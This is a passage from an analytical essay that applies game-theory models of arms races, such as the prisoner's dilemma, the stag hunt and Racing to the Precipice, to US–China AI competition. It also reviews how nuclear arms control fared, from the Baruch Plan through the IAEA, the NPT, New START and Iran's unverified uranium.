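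Richardson tested his arms race equations on the military spending of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914, and took its exponential growth as support. But Smith points out that spending can grow in the same way because of a powerful arms industry at home, or because both sides are responding to a third country. Growth in AI chip sales is equally ambiguous evidence of a race.

An AI race may also lack the fatigue that stabilises Richardson's model. Warships are a continuing expense, but AI models can bring in revenue and be used to build their successors. If each advance made the next one easier, the fatigue coefficient a could become negative, and AI would keep growing even if neither country reacted to the other. Easing the rivalry between them would therefore not be enough to stop the growth.

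### Assurance or enforcement?

Game theory adds the decisions that Richardson left out. In each table below, states A and B choose whether to hold back or race. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second.

In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does:

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

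Both states race and get one point each, although each would get three if both held back. Reassurance does not help, because a state certain that its rival would hold back would still gain by racing. An outside body would have to enforce restraint by making racing less attractive. Here, any penalty worth more than one point would be enough. If inspectors caught only half the violations, the penalty would have to be worth more than two.

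States that face each other repeatedly can sometimes maintain restraint without an enforcer. A state that cheats gains one point immediately, but if its rival then races forever, it loses two points in every later round. It should keep holding back if it values each round more than a third as much as the one before. Restraint breaks down if cheating once wins the race outright, because there are no later rounds in which to punish the cheater.

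The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone:

| Stag hunt | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman see in the race for superintelligence. Each state prefers to hold back if its rival does, so no punishment is needed. But with these payoffs, a state should hold back only if it is more than two-thirds confident that its rival will too. An international body could provide that confidence by inspecting both sides and reporting its findings. This is called assurance, and it takes much less power than enforcement.

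In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses:

| Chicken | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both states do worst if both race, so each would give way if it were sure that the other would not. Each therefore has a reason to look as stubborn as possible, for instance by publicly ruling out any limit. A mediator could propose which state gives way and what it receives in return. Getting both to hold back would again require enforcement, since either could gain a point by racing.

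Researchers disagree about which game the AI race resembles. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats it as a prisoner's dilemma. In its formula, a state's security is its own AI capability minus its opponent's capability multiplied by a "rivalry coefficient". So a state that pauses to improve safety is always less secure if its opponent keeps going. But the formula has no term for a disaster that would hurt both states.

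Adding a shared risk can change the game. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma above, racing by either or both states created a risk of disaster that lowered each state's payoff by two points. If both held back, each would still get three points. If only one raced, it would get two points instead of four, and its rival would get minus two. If both raced, each would get minus one. This is a stag hunt, because each state now does best by copying the other. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) likewise finds that adding shared risks such as misalignment could create conditions for cooperation. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon) combines both games in one model, which also allows for beliefs about costs and how soon general intelligence will arrive.

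Much of the dispute about which game states are playing is therefore about how likely and how bad a disaster would be. A scientific panel could help settle this even without the power to inspect or punish. If it convinced both governments that the danger was real and shared, assurance that the other side would hold back might be enough where enforcement had seemed necessary.

### When knowing about a rival raises the danger

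States also choose how carefully to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and then chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Safety slows a team down, but the winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works without causing a disaster.

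A team gets one point if it builds AI successfully and nothing if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds instead, the team gets one point minus its enmity. An enmity of 0 means the team does not mind who wins, and an enmity of 1 makes a rival's success as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If enmity is 1, the other team loses nothing by abandoning every precaution. To stay in front, the leader can then choose a safety level of at most 0.3, so there is a 70% chance of disaster. If enmity were 0.5, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.6, and the chance would fall to 40%.

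The average danger depends on what the teams know and how many of them there are. If enmity is 1 and the maximum capability is 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

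A strong team that knows only its own capability can assume it is probably well ahead and take more care. If it learns that a rival is close behind, it takes fewer precautions. A team that does not know even its own capability is the most careful, because it can't tell whether cutting corners would help. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were nearly that ignorant, but companies can now measure their own models fairly well. So the useful comparison is between the last two rows, where disclosure makes a moderate difference with two teams and almost none with five.

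Reducing enmity helps more. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 would reduce the danger between two teams that know each other's capabilities from 42% to 23%. When enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, teams can be more careful if they know each other's capabilities than if they keep them secret.

In this model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) allows for luck. A number called decisiveness sets how much a lead counts. A state whose performance is 0.1 ahead of its rival's has a 52% chance of winning if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6, and 99% if it is 50. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety then gives a state a much better chance of winning.

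When information is public, rivals who are far apart learn that racing is nearly pointless, but rivals who are close learn that a little recklessness could win. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' main example, openness is safer than secrecy when decisiveness is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. This threshold depends on the level of enmity and range of capabilities they chose, so it does not apply generally.

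They use the missile gap to illustrate the harm secrecy can do, and Sputnik to illustrate the harm openness can do. Sputnik showed the United States that a close rival was ahead, and it sped up its delayed satellite programme and launched its first satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but they do not test the model, since it was easy to choose examples that fit. South Africa also had no neighbour capable of racing it.

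The finding that disclosure can be dangerous comes from models in which states choose their level of safety once and cannot make agreements, so it does not by itself show that an international body should not test every country's AI systems. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can watch each other and change speed at any time. Hidden progress makes it harder for them to keep to a safe pace, because a firm can build up a larger lead before its rival notices and responds. News of a close rival may be harmful when there is no agreement, but an agreement is hard to sustain without some way to detect cheating. An inspector could try to detect cheating without causing that harm by reporting only whether each country was within a limit, though countries would still lose some secrecy.

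### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues ask when a state would choose to pause the development of superintelligence for purely selfish reasons. In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. Racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe and pausing carries none. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers but warn that such surveys are very uncertain.

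A state gets one point if it wins safely. If its rival wins safely, it gets one point minus the winner's advantage, so it gets nothing when the winner takes all. Both states lose C points in a catastrophe. If C is 5, losing control of AI is five times as bad as a safe win is good.

Racing also makes a state faster, and how much this helps depends on technological uncertainty. If uncertainty is low and the states are evenly matched, a lone racer beats a rival that has paused about 82% of the time. The formulas that Roussel and his co-authors derive give two thresholds for such states:

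| Conditions | C above which a state pauses if its rival pauses | C above which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, moderate uncertainty (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (0.7), low uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6, and both pause if it is above 8.9. Between these values they are in a stag hunt, where each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Uncertainty makes pausing more attractive because a racer is less sure of winning, and a smaller winner's advantage makes losing less harmful.

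A large gap between the states creates a new problem. Suppose the winner takes all, uncertainty is low, and the leader would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. If C were between about 1.4 and 3.6, the leader would pause and the laggard would race to overtake it. Many Americans who oppose a pause fear that China would do this. But if C were above 3.6, both would pause without having to trust each other, whereas evenly matched states would need a C of 8.9. A clear lead can therefore make restraint easier to sustain if both sides fear catastrophe enough.

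*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the leader in a technology race shares other discoveries in return for the laggard giving up one technology. The pact can be self-enforcing because each side loses the benefits if it breaks the deal. When the rewards for being first are high, however, the pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is within certain limits.

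The thresholds in the moratorium model look surprisingly low. Anyone who thinks human extinction would be more than nine times as bad as winning would be good should already want to pause. The most likely reason governments have not paused is that they doubt the 15% risk. If racing gave the same advantage in speed but carried only a 1% risk, the thresholds in the first row would rise to about 38 and 171. For a leader who thinks there is no risk, as Trump seems to, no value of C would be high enough to justify a pause. Fudenberg and Koh find a similar pattern. When the danger is low, the firms in their model can only be expected to race. At intermediate levels either racing or restraint can last, and at high levels racing is no longer stable.

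Roussel and his colleagues accept that room for a moratorium is currently limited, but think it is growing because people take the danger more seriously. They cite the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley in 2023, and a poll that year in which 61% of Americans saw AI as a threat to humanity. This is weak evidence about C, which measures what a government would give up to avoid catastrophe, because signing a declaration requires a government to give up almost nothing.

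The model also makes a moratorium look more attractive than it would be. Two states that pause in the model are still competing, and one of them eventually wins safely. Pausing is therefore a perfectly safe route to superintelligence, and the states lose nothing by the delay. States would find it harder to accept a ban that postponed the benefits of superintelligence for decades or left some risk of catastrophe. The results support careful development more strongly than they support a long prohibition.

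### Politicians, companies and third countries

Most of these models treat a state as a single person with steady aims. Some of Richardson's critics thought domestic interests drove arms programmes and the foreign rival was largely an excuse. Roussel et al. also acknowledge that elections can make a government put short-term gains ahead of the country's long-term interest. A president with two years left in office might prefer a breakthrough now to a smaller risk of disaster under a successor.

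Companies within one country also race against each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI companies during the period in which AI automates its own development and then surpasses human scientists. If the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen for their joint benefit, it lasts 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. The companies move faster in a race because each wants to win the prize and counts only its own share of the losses. If one company slows down alone, the others slow only part of the way.

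In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House that provides for safety audits but does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race, since each company would still gain as much by going faster. A binding American speed limit could remove much of the pressure that American companies put on each other without needing China's consent, although they would still fear Chinese competitors.

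Adding a third country can turn a stable race into a runaway one. Suppose three countries each have a fatigue of 1 and react to each of the others with a strength of 0.6. Any two of them alone would settle, because each country's reaction of 0.6 is below its fatigue. With all three, each country's total reaction is 1.2, which exceeds its fatigue, so the race never settles. This is a good formal argument for including more than two powers in an agreement, but only if the third country is strong enough for the others to react to it, and few countries are that strong in frontier AI.

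### Which of the numbers has anyone measured?

Researchers have tried hardest to measure Richardson's reaction terms, but Smith reports that studies of military spending have found only limited evidence of stable equations like Richardson's. Spending by India and Pakistan seemed to fit such equations from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern broke down at about the time both countries became nuclear powers. Estimates also change with the measure of spending and the statistical method.

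In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. A safe move took a player forward one step, while an unsafe move took them one and a half but increased their own risk of a setback. Other things being equal, a player's odds of making an unsafe move nearly doubled if the opponent had just made one. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference.

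These players responded more to their rival than to the danger, which is roughly how Richardson thought countries behaved. But the researchers found the effect of the opponent's moves in an exploratory analysis, after the hypotheses they had registered in advance failed. The risk also fell only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. And volunteers may behave very differently from governments, which have advisers and months to decide.

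The other numbers are mostly judgements. Analysts can estimate that China is about seven months behind, but nobody knows how to convert that gap into a probability of losing. Emery-Xu and his co-authors admit that decisiveness is difficult to quantify, and suggest looking at how confident officials and scientists are about the remaining steps. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and describes the results as illustrations rather than estimates. Enmity and the harm from losing control are assumptions in all of these models.

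How strongly the United States and China react to each other may be the easiest of these quantities to estimate, because analysts can already count many of the chips each country buys. They could check whether a surge in one country's purchases regularly follows a surge in the other's. They would still have to rule out common causes, such as a worldwide boom in demand for AI, which would be difficult with only a few years of data from two countries.

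## What international bodies did about nuclear weapons

The United Nations has tried to restrain nuclear weapons for almost as long as it has existed, so they are the longest test of whether an international body can calm a technology race. To judge each attempt, it helps to ask whether the powers involved were still rivals, whether they changed what they did, whether anyone checked, and whether an international body brought about the change or only recorded a deal that governments had made elsewhere.

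Warhead numbers give a rough measure of the rivalry. The world had fewer than 20 in 1947, about 70,000 at the peak in 1986 and about 12,200 at the start of 2025, including some 2,600 that had been retired but not yet dismantled. The fall of more than four-fifths since the peak is clearly de-escalation, but it began 40 years after the UN took up the problem.

### The Baruch Plan

In January 1946, the General Assembly's first resolution created the UN Atomic Energy Commission to plan the elimination of atomic weapons. Its members were the Security Council states and Canada. Only the United States then had the bomb, and the Soviet Union was working hard to build one.

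The American proposal grew out of the Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946, largely written by a panel led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The panel thought inspections alone would fail, because a country could run a plant for electricity and later divert the material to bombs. It therefore proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all uranium mines and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Any such mine or plant in national hands would then be a violation, which is much easier to detect than the misuse of a legal one. The Authority would spread its plants among several countries, so that no country would gain a great advantage if the scheme collapsed.

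The report had a technical weakness. It relied on "denaturing" reactor fuel with an additive that would make it hard to use in a bomb (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). Other scientists criticised the idea as soon as the report was public, and it has never worked.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Harry Truman had chosen as the American delegate, presented a revised plan on 14 June. He told the Commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", in a speech quoted by Williams (2005). Baruch left more of the mining and refining to private companies and made three changes that mattered to Moscow:

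- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
- No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment.
- The first step would be a survey of each country's raw materials, which would force the Soviet Union to reveal secrets while the United States kept its bombs.

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that countries ban atomic weapons and destroy them within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each government would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would remain. Two UN committees would exchange scientific information and monitor compliance.

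The plans put the same steps in opposite orders. Baruch's plan required the Soviet Union to accept inspections first, trusting that the United States would disarm afterward. Gromyko's required the United States to disarm first and then trust the Soviet Union not to build a bomb in secret. Either country could reasonably fear that the other would not carry out the rest of the plan.

On 30 December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not take effect without Soviet consent. Talks continued, and in June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the majority's plan. The Commission suspended its work in July 1949, a month before the first Soviet atomic test. By then the United States had more than 100 bombs, and ten years later the two countries had more than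 10,000 warheads between them. The talks took place during an active rivalry, neither side changed its behaviour, and there was no agreement to verify.

### Why the plan failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think the negotiations would have failed even without some of the causes. The United States and the Soviet Union mistrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. By the middle of 1946, Truman's administration had given up hope of agreement and was negotiating mainly for propaganda. The Soviet government was doing much the same, and also hoped to learn about the American bomb.

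Much of the public argument was about the veto, which was probably the least important issue. Critics such as the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war with it whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had told the American public so often that removing the veto was essential that it was hard for him to back down. Supporters of AI limits who insist on removing the veto might make the same mistake.

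Secrecy also led to bad decisions in the American government. In January 1946, military planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven. Truman was visibly shocked to learn in 1947 how few there were. Most officials also believed the Soviet Union was many years from building a bomb, so holding out for better terms seemed safe.

The most hopeful of Zaidi and Dafoe's nine lessons is that a radical idea can quickly become official policy. Within a year of Hiroshima, the United States, then the only country with the bomb, had formally offered to give it up. Scientists supplied the details, public fear made people listen to them, and some hard-headed officials came to support the idea. Secretary of State James Byrnes, for example, had expected the bomb to help him in negotiations and changed his mind when it did not. But such support can be shallow, and trying to cooperate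 has its own dangers, such as giving away secrets and getting nothing in return.

These lessons come from a single case, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that one accident could have changed its outcome. They also rely mostly on American records, because historians have had less access to Soviet ones. The case shows that a majority of ten to none put very little pressure on a great power that had decided to refuse, but it does not show that UN control of a dangerous technology can never work.

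### The International Atomic Energy Agency

In December 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower proposed his "Atoms for Peace" plan to the UN General Assembly. The nuclear powers would give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would supply it to other countries for peaceful use. Eisenhower hoped this would also shrink the stocks available for bombs. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but the nuclear powers never handed over enough uranium to affect their arsenals. Its main contribution to peace has been safeguards, the inspections and accounting used to check whether anyone has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

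Safeguards work much like a financial audit. A government declares all its nuclear material and where it is, and reports every significant change. Inspectors then visit, count and weigh the material, and take samples to confirm what it is. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container.

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg and ships out 150 kg. It should have 1,050 kg left. If inspectors find only 1,042 kg, the 8 kg shortfall is as much as the IAEA thinks a country needs for its first bomb. But if their instruments are accurate to 1%, the measurement could be wrong by about 10 kg, and perhaps nothing is missing. Accounting alone can't rule out a theft at a large plant, so inspectors also rely heavily on the cameras and seals.

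The original system mostly checked what governments had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had been working on a bomb in secret, partly at a site they had visited regularly. In 1997 the IAEA adopted a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. It gives inspectors more information, short-notice access to more places and the right to collect dust that may contain traces of undeclared work. More than 140 countries have accepted the protocol, but it is voluntary.

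Inspectors can also detect a violation without being able to stop it. In 1992, IAEA samples suggested that North Korea had made more plutonium than it admitted. The agency reported this to the Security Council the following year, but North Korea continued its programme, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In Iraq, powerful governments ignored the agency's correct findings. Inspectors told the Security Council in March 2003 that they had found no sign of a revived nuclear programme. The United States and its allies invaded less than two weeks later and found no sign of one either.

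The five countries recognised as nuclear powers by the Non-Proliferation Treaty are also the five permanent members of the Security Council. They let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect some civilian sites, but they do not have to open their weapons programmes. The IAEA's record is therefore good evidence that an international body can check countries that have given up a weapon, but there is almost nothing in it to show that such a body can check two rivals that are still building one.

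### The 1963 test ban

The UN came closer to influencing the superpowers on nuclear testing. In 1954, fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a halt to testing. In 1955, the General Assembly created a scientific committee to study radiation, and its reports gave every government the same evidence about fallout.

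From 1962, the superpowers discussed a test ban in an 18-nation committee they co-chaired in Geneva. They could not agree on how to check for underground tests, which resemble small earthquakes. The United States wanted at least seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. In August 1962, Britain and the United States proposed to the committee a ban on all but underground tests in the meantime, and the General Assembly suggested the same in November.

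After the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both superpowers, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow in July 1963 and finished a treaty in less than two weeks. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty needed no inspectors because each country could detect such explosions with its own instruments.

All three stopped testing above ground, and fallout decreased sharply, but they kept developing weapons. The United States carried out most of its roughly 1,000 tests after the treaty, nearly all of them underground. France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. The ban greatly reduced the harm to other countries but hardly slowed the arms race. A limit on AI could similarly protect outsiders, for instance by forbidding the release of models that help people make biological weapons, while the leading countries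 kept competing.

The UN's evidence and resolutions probably made the treaty more likely, although it is hard to say by how much. The three nuclear powers wrote the text themselves, after a crisis the UN had not caused.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The rivals also shared an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963, President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s. Ireland had proposed a treaty at the UN in 1958, and the General Assembly unanimously supported the idea in 1961.

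Little happened until the superpowers agreed on terms. In August 1967, they gave the Geneva committee identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, with the article on inspections left blank because they were still arguing about it. Other governments then won some changes, and the General Assembly endorsed the treaty in June 1968. It took effect in 1970.

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In return, they gained access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. Almost every country has joined the treaty, but India, Israel and Pakistan never did. Those three, North Korea and the five nuclear powers recognised by the treaty make nine nuclear-armed countries, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

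Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports one explanation for why this treaty succeeded where the Baruch Plan failed. Soviet leaders saw the Baruch Plan as a way to keep the United States permanently ahead. By the 1960s, however, each superpower could destroy the other, and neither would gain from the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries. On this account, a treaty on AI may have to wait until the United States and China both feel vulnerable, or at least agree on what a stable balance would look like.

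The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop the superpowers from adding to their arsenals. The world had about 38,000 warheads when the treaty took effect, and almost twice as many 16 years later.

### Did the treaty stop countries from getting the bomb?

Countries that join the treaty pursue nuclear weapons less often than countries that do not, but the treaty may not be the reason. Suppose 90 countries with no interest in nuclear weapons join, while ten that want them stay out and five of those ten build them. No members and half of the non-members would then have nuclear weapons, even if the treaty had no effect.

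The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to solve this problem in 2016. They first used what was known about each country to estimate how likely it was to ratify the treaty in a given year. They then compared members with non-members that had been about equally likely to join. If two countries are alike in every way that matters except membership, a difference in their behaviour is probably due to the treaty.

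States outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had an estimated 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members, according to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a review of the evidence from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. These percentages depend on the circumstances researchers assume, so the almost sixfold gap is more informative than either figure alone.

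Researchers using this method can match countries only on things they can measure. A government that wants a bomb has good reason to hide its plans, so two countries that look the same may have very different intentions. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledged this, and calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. Earlier work was less favourable to the treaty. Of the 13 statistical studies they reviewed, six linked it to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no clear link.

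A country's reasons for joining the treaty also matter. The CSIS review distinguishes between governments that never wanted a bomb, those that joined reluctantly under pressure, and those whose later leaders regretted joining. The treaty makes no difference to the first group, but it can restrain the others, because expelling inspectors would reveal their plans. American pressure was sometimes decisive. It helped end secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan, which both depended on the United States for protection.

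The treaty probably reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, with much help from the superpowers, and is the UN system's best result in this area. But the two superpowers, which were racing each other, wrote its rules, and most of the countries it restrained were not in such a race.

### The treaties between Washington and Moscow

The superpowers negotiated over their own arsenals in private. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) produced a 1972 agreement that froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. But the agreement did not limit warheads, and both sides were learning to put several on each missile. An American Minuteman III could carry three, so the same number of launchers could threaten three times as many targets. A limit on AI chips could fail in the same way if developers learned to do more with each chip.

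The campaign group ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* argues that SALT still helped make possible later treaties that did cut arsenals. The two governments gained practice in negotiating and in checking each other by satellite, but they did not start eliminating missiles until relations improved under the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, with inspectors from the other side watching.

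The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) followed in July 1991 and limited each side to 6,000 long-range warheads under its counting rules. Its successor, New START, signed in 2010, set a limit of 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. The two sides made some of the fastest cuts without a treaty. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush and Gorbachev each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, and neither asked for inspections.

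| Step | Live rivalry? | What changed | Who checked | Role of international bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946–49 | Yes | Nothing | Nobody | Hosted the talks |
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes | Three powers stopped testing above ground | Each power, from a distance | Supplied evidence and pressure |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Yes, but with a shared aim | Fewer countries sought weapons | IAEA | Amended a superpower draft, then ran inspections |
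| SALT, 1972 | Yes | Launchers levelled off and warheads grew | Each power, by satellite | None |
| INF, 1987 | Easing | 2,692 missiles destroyed | American and Soviet inspectors | None |
| START and New START, 1991–2026 | Mostly easing, then renewed | Large cuts in long-range warheads | American and Russian inspectors | None |

The deepest cuts to nuclear arsenals came without any help from international bodies, which supports the case for having the leading powers agree on AI first. But the rivalry was already fading, so it is hard to tell how much the treaties reduced it and how much its decline helped the treaties. The Soviet Union was also running out of money. An AI treaty would have to work while both powers were rich and confident, and when the superpowers were in that position, they agreed only to limits that let them keep building weapons.

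### The nuclear order in 2026

The two-power approach has since fared badly. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it. Inspections under New START stopped during the coronavirus pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its main limits for another year, but Trump declined and asked for a wider deal including China (Arms Control Association's *Multilateral Arms Control after New START*).

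No such deal was near by the end of 2026. In September, the Kremlin said that arms control talks with Washington should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026). Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms control talks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

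China refuses to join the United States and Russia in nuclear arms cuts because its arsenal is much smaller. It had about 600 warheads in 2025, while the other two had more than 5,000 each.

Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, a Washington group that supports disarmament, called the Shenzhen meeting a missed opportunity. In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he points out that the five recognised nuclear powers have held a formal dialogue since 2010 without tangible results. He wants all five to freeze the size of their forces while the United States and Russia negotiate a successor to New START. A freeze would be easier to agree on than cuts, but China might see it as a way to keep its forces permanently behind.

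The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty normally meet every five years to review it, and their decisions need consensus. In 2015, the United States, Britain and Canada blocked the final text over a plan for a Middle East free of nuclear weapons. In 2022, Russia blocked it over wording about the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine, which Russian troops had occupied. The next review, in the spring of 2026, did not advance disarmament either. Kimball wrote in December that the major nuclear powers had made no progress for more than 15 years. Frustration with the lack of progress had already led other governments to negotiate the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons without those powers.

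### Losing sight of Iran's uranium

Iran is a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires it to accept safeguards. On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of them. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined the bombing of Iran's nuclear sites. Iran has not let inspectors return to the bombed sites since, and more nuclear sites were hit in a second war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

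Before the attacks, inspectors could follow Iran's uranium closely. They estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, on 13 June 2025. By the IAEA's measure, that is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In September 2026, the agency said it could no longer establish the stockpile's size, composition or location (EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026)). In November, it was also "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared but never let it inspect (Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026)).

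At an IAEA board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Tehran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the loss of monitoring confused cause and effect (Press TV, Iranian state media, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*, 2026). Both sides have a point. Iran still has a legal duty to admit inspectors, and it had restricted their access for years before the attacks. But a government that expects more bombing has an obvious reason not to reveal where its uranium is.

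The attacks destroyed or badly damaged most of Iran's enrichment plants, but they also left the world unable to account for the country's uranium. Threatening sabotage to deter dangerous AI projects carries a similar risk. An attack on a data centre might delay a project, but outsiders could then lose track of the surviving researchers and copies of the model.

### What carries over to AI

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. She finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. It supplies ideas such as deterrence, shows which policies are likely to fail, and makes bold proposals seem less far-fetched, since governments once seriously discussed handing every uranium mine to an international authority. However, her sample probably makes the comparison look more useful than it is, because she chose works that use nuclear history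 to advise on AI and left out those that discuss the analogy without studying a nuclear case closely.

The clearest parallel between nuclear weapons and AI is control of a scarce physical input. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a few expensive factories, so many proposals for checking limits on AI begin with chips. But chips are not radioactive, and they have many harmless uses. Unlike a bomb, a trained model can also be copied, and anyone who steals the file can run it on far fewer chips than it took to train.

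Soviet spies got through the Manhattan Project's security and obtained nuclear secrets, as the philosopher Toby Ord notes in work that Hatz reviews. He concludes that AI developers should not leave safety research until just before they build very powerful systems, because rivals would be close behind, leaving little time. This counts against Aschenbrenner's plan to spend an American lead on safety at the last moment.

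Some differences make AI harder to restrain than nuclear weapons were. Private companies lead its development, and no event like Hiroshima has convinced governments of the danger. Zaidi and Dafoe add that beyond a certain number, additional nuclear weapons are less useful. A country that can survive an attack and still destroy its enemy gains little from another thousand warheads, so it can stop building them. Nobody has identified a similar level for AI, and a better model might always bring a further advantage.

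These differences explain why much of the work Hatz reviewed is sceptical of copying the IAEA exactly for AI, even though several leaders have proposed something similar. Some researchers would combine parts of the IAEA with parts of other bodies, such as those for aviation and climate science. An AI agency would also need the power to inspect the leading AI countries, the United States and China. The IAEA lacks a comparable power, since nuclear safeguards largely exempt the leading nuclear states.

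Time may be an even greater problem. Governments took 12 years after Hiroshima to open the IAEA, and another 40 to agree to give it stronger powers to look for undeclared sites. If they moved ten times as fast on AI, the same steps would take about five years. By then, at the growth rate Epoch AI measured, the computing capacity of AI chips sold each quarter would have grown about a hundredfold.

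## What international bodies did about space, biological, chemical, laser and cyber weapons

Nuclear weapons may be an unfairly hard test for international bodies, because no other weapon mattered as much to the superpowers. Governments have also negotiated over space weapons, biological and chemical weapons, blinding lasers and cyberattacks. The same four questions apply to these cases as to the nuclear agreements, covering rivalry, behaviour, verification and the role of international bodies.

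### Keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit

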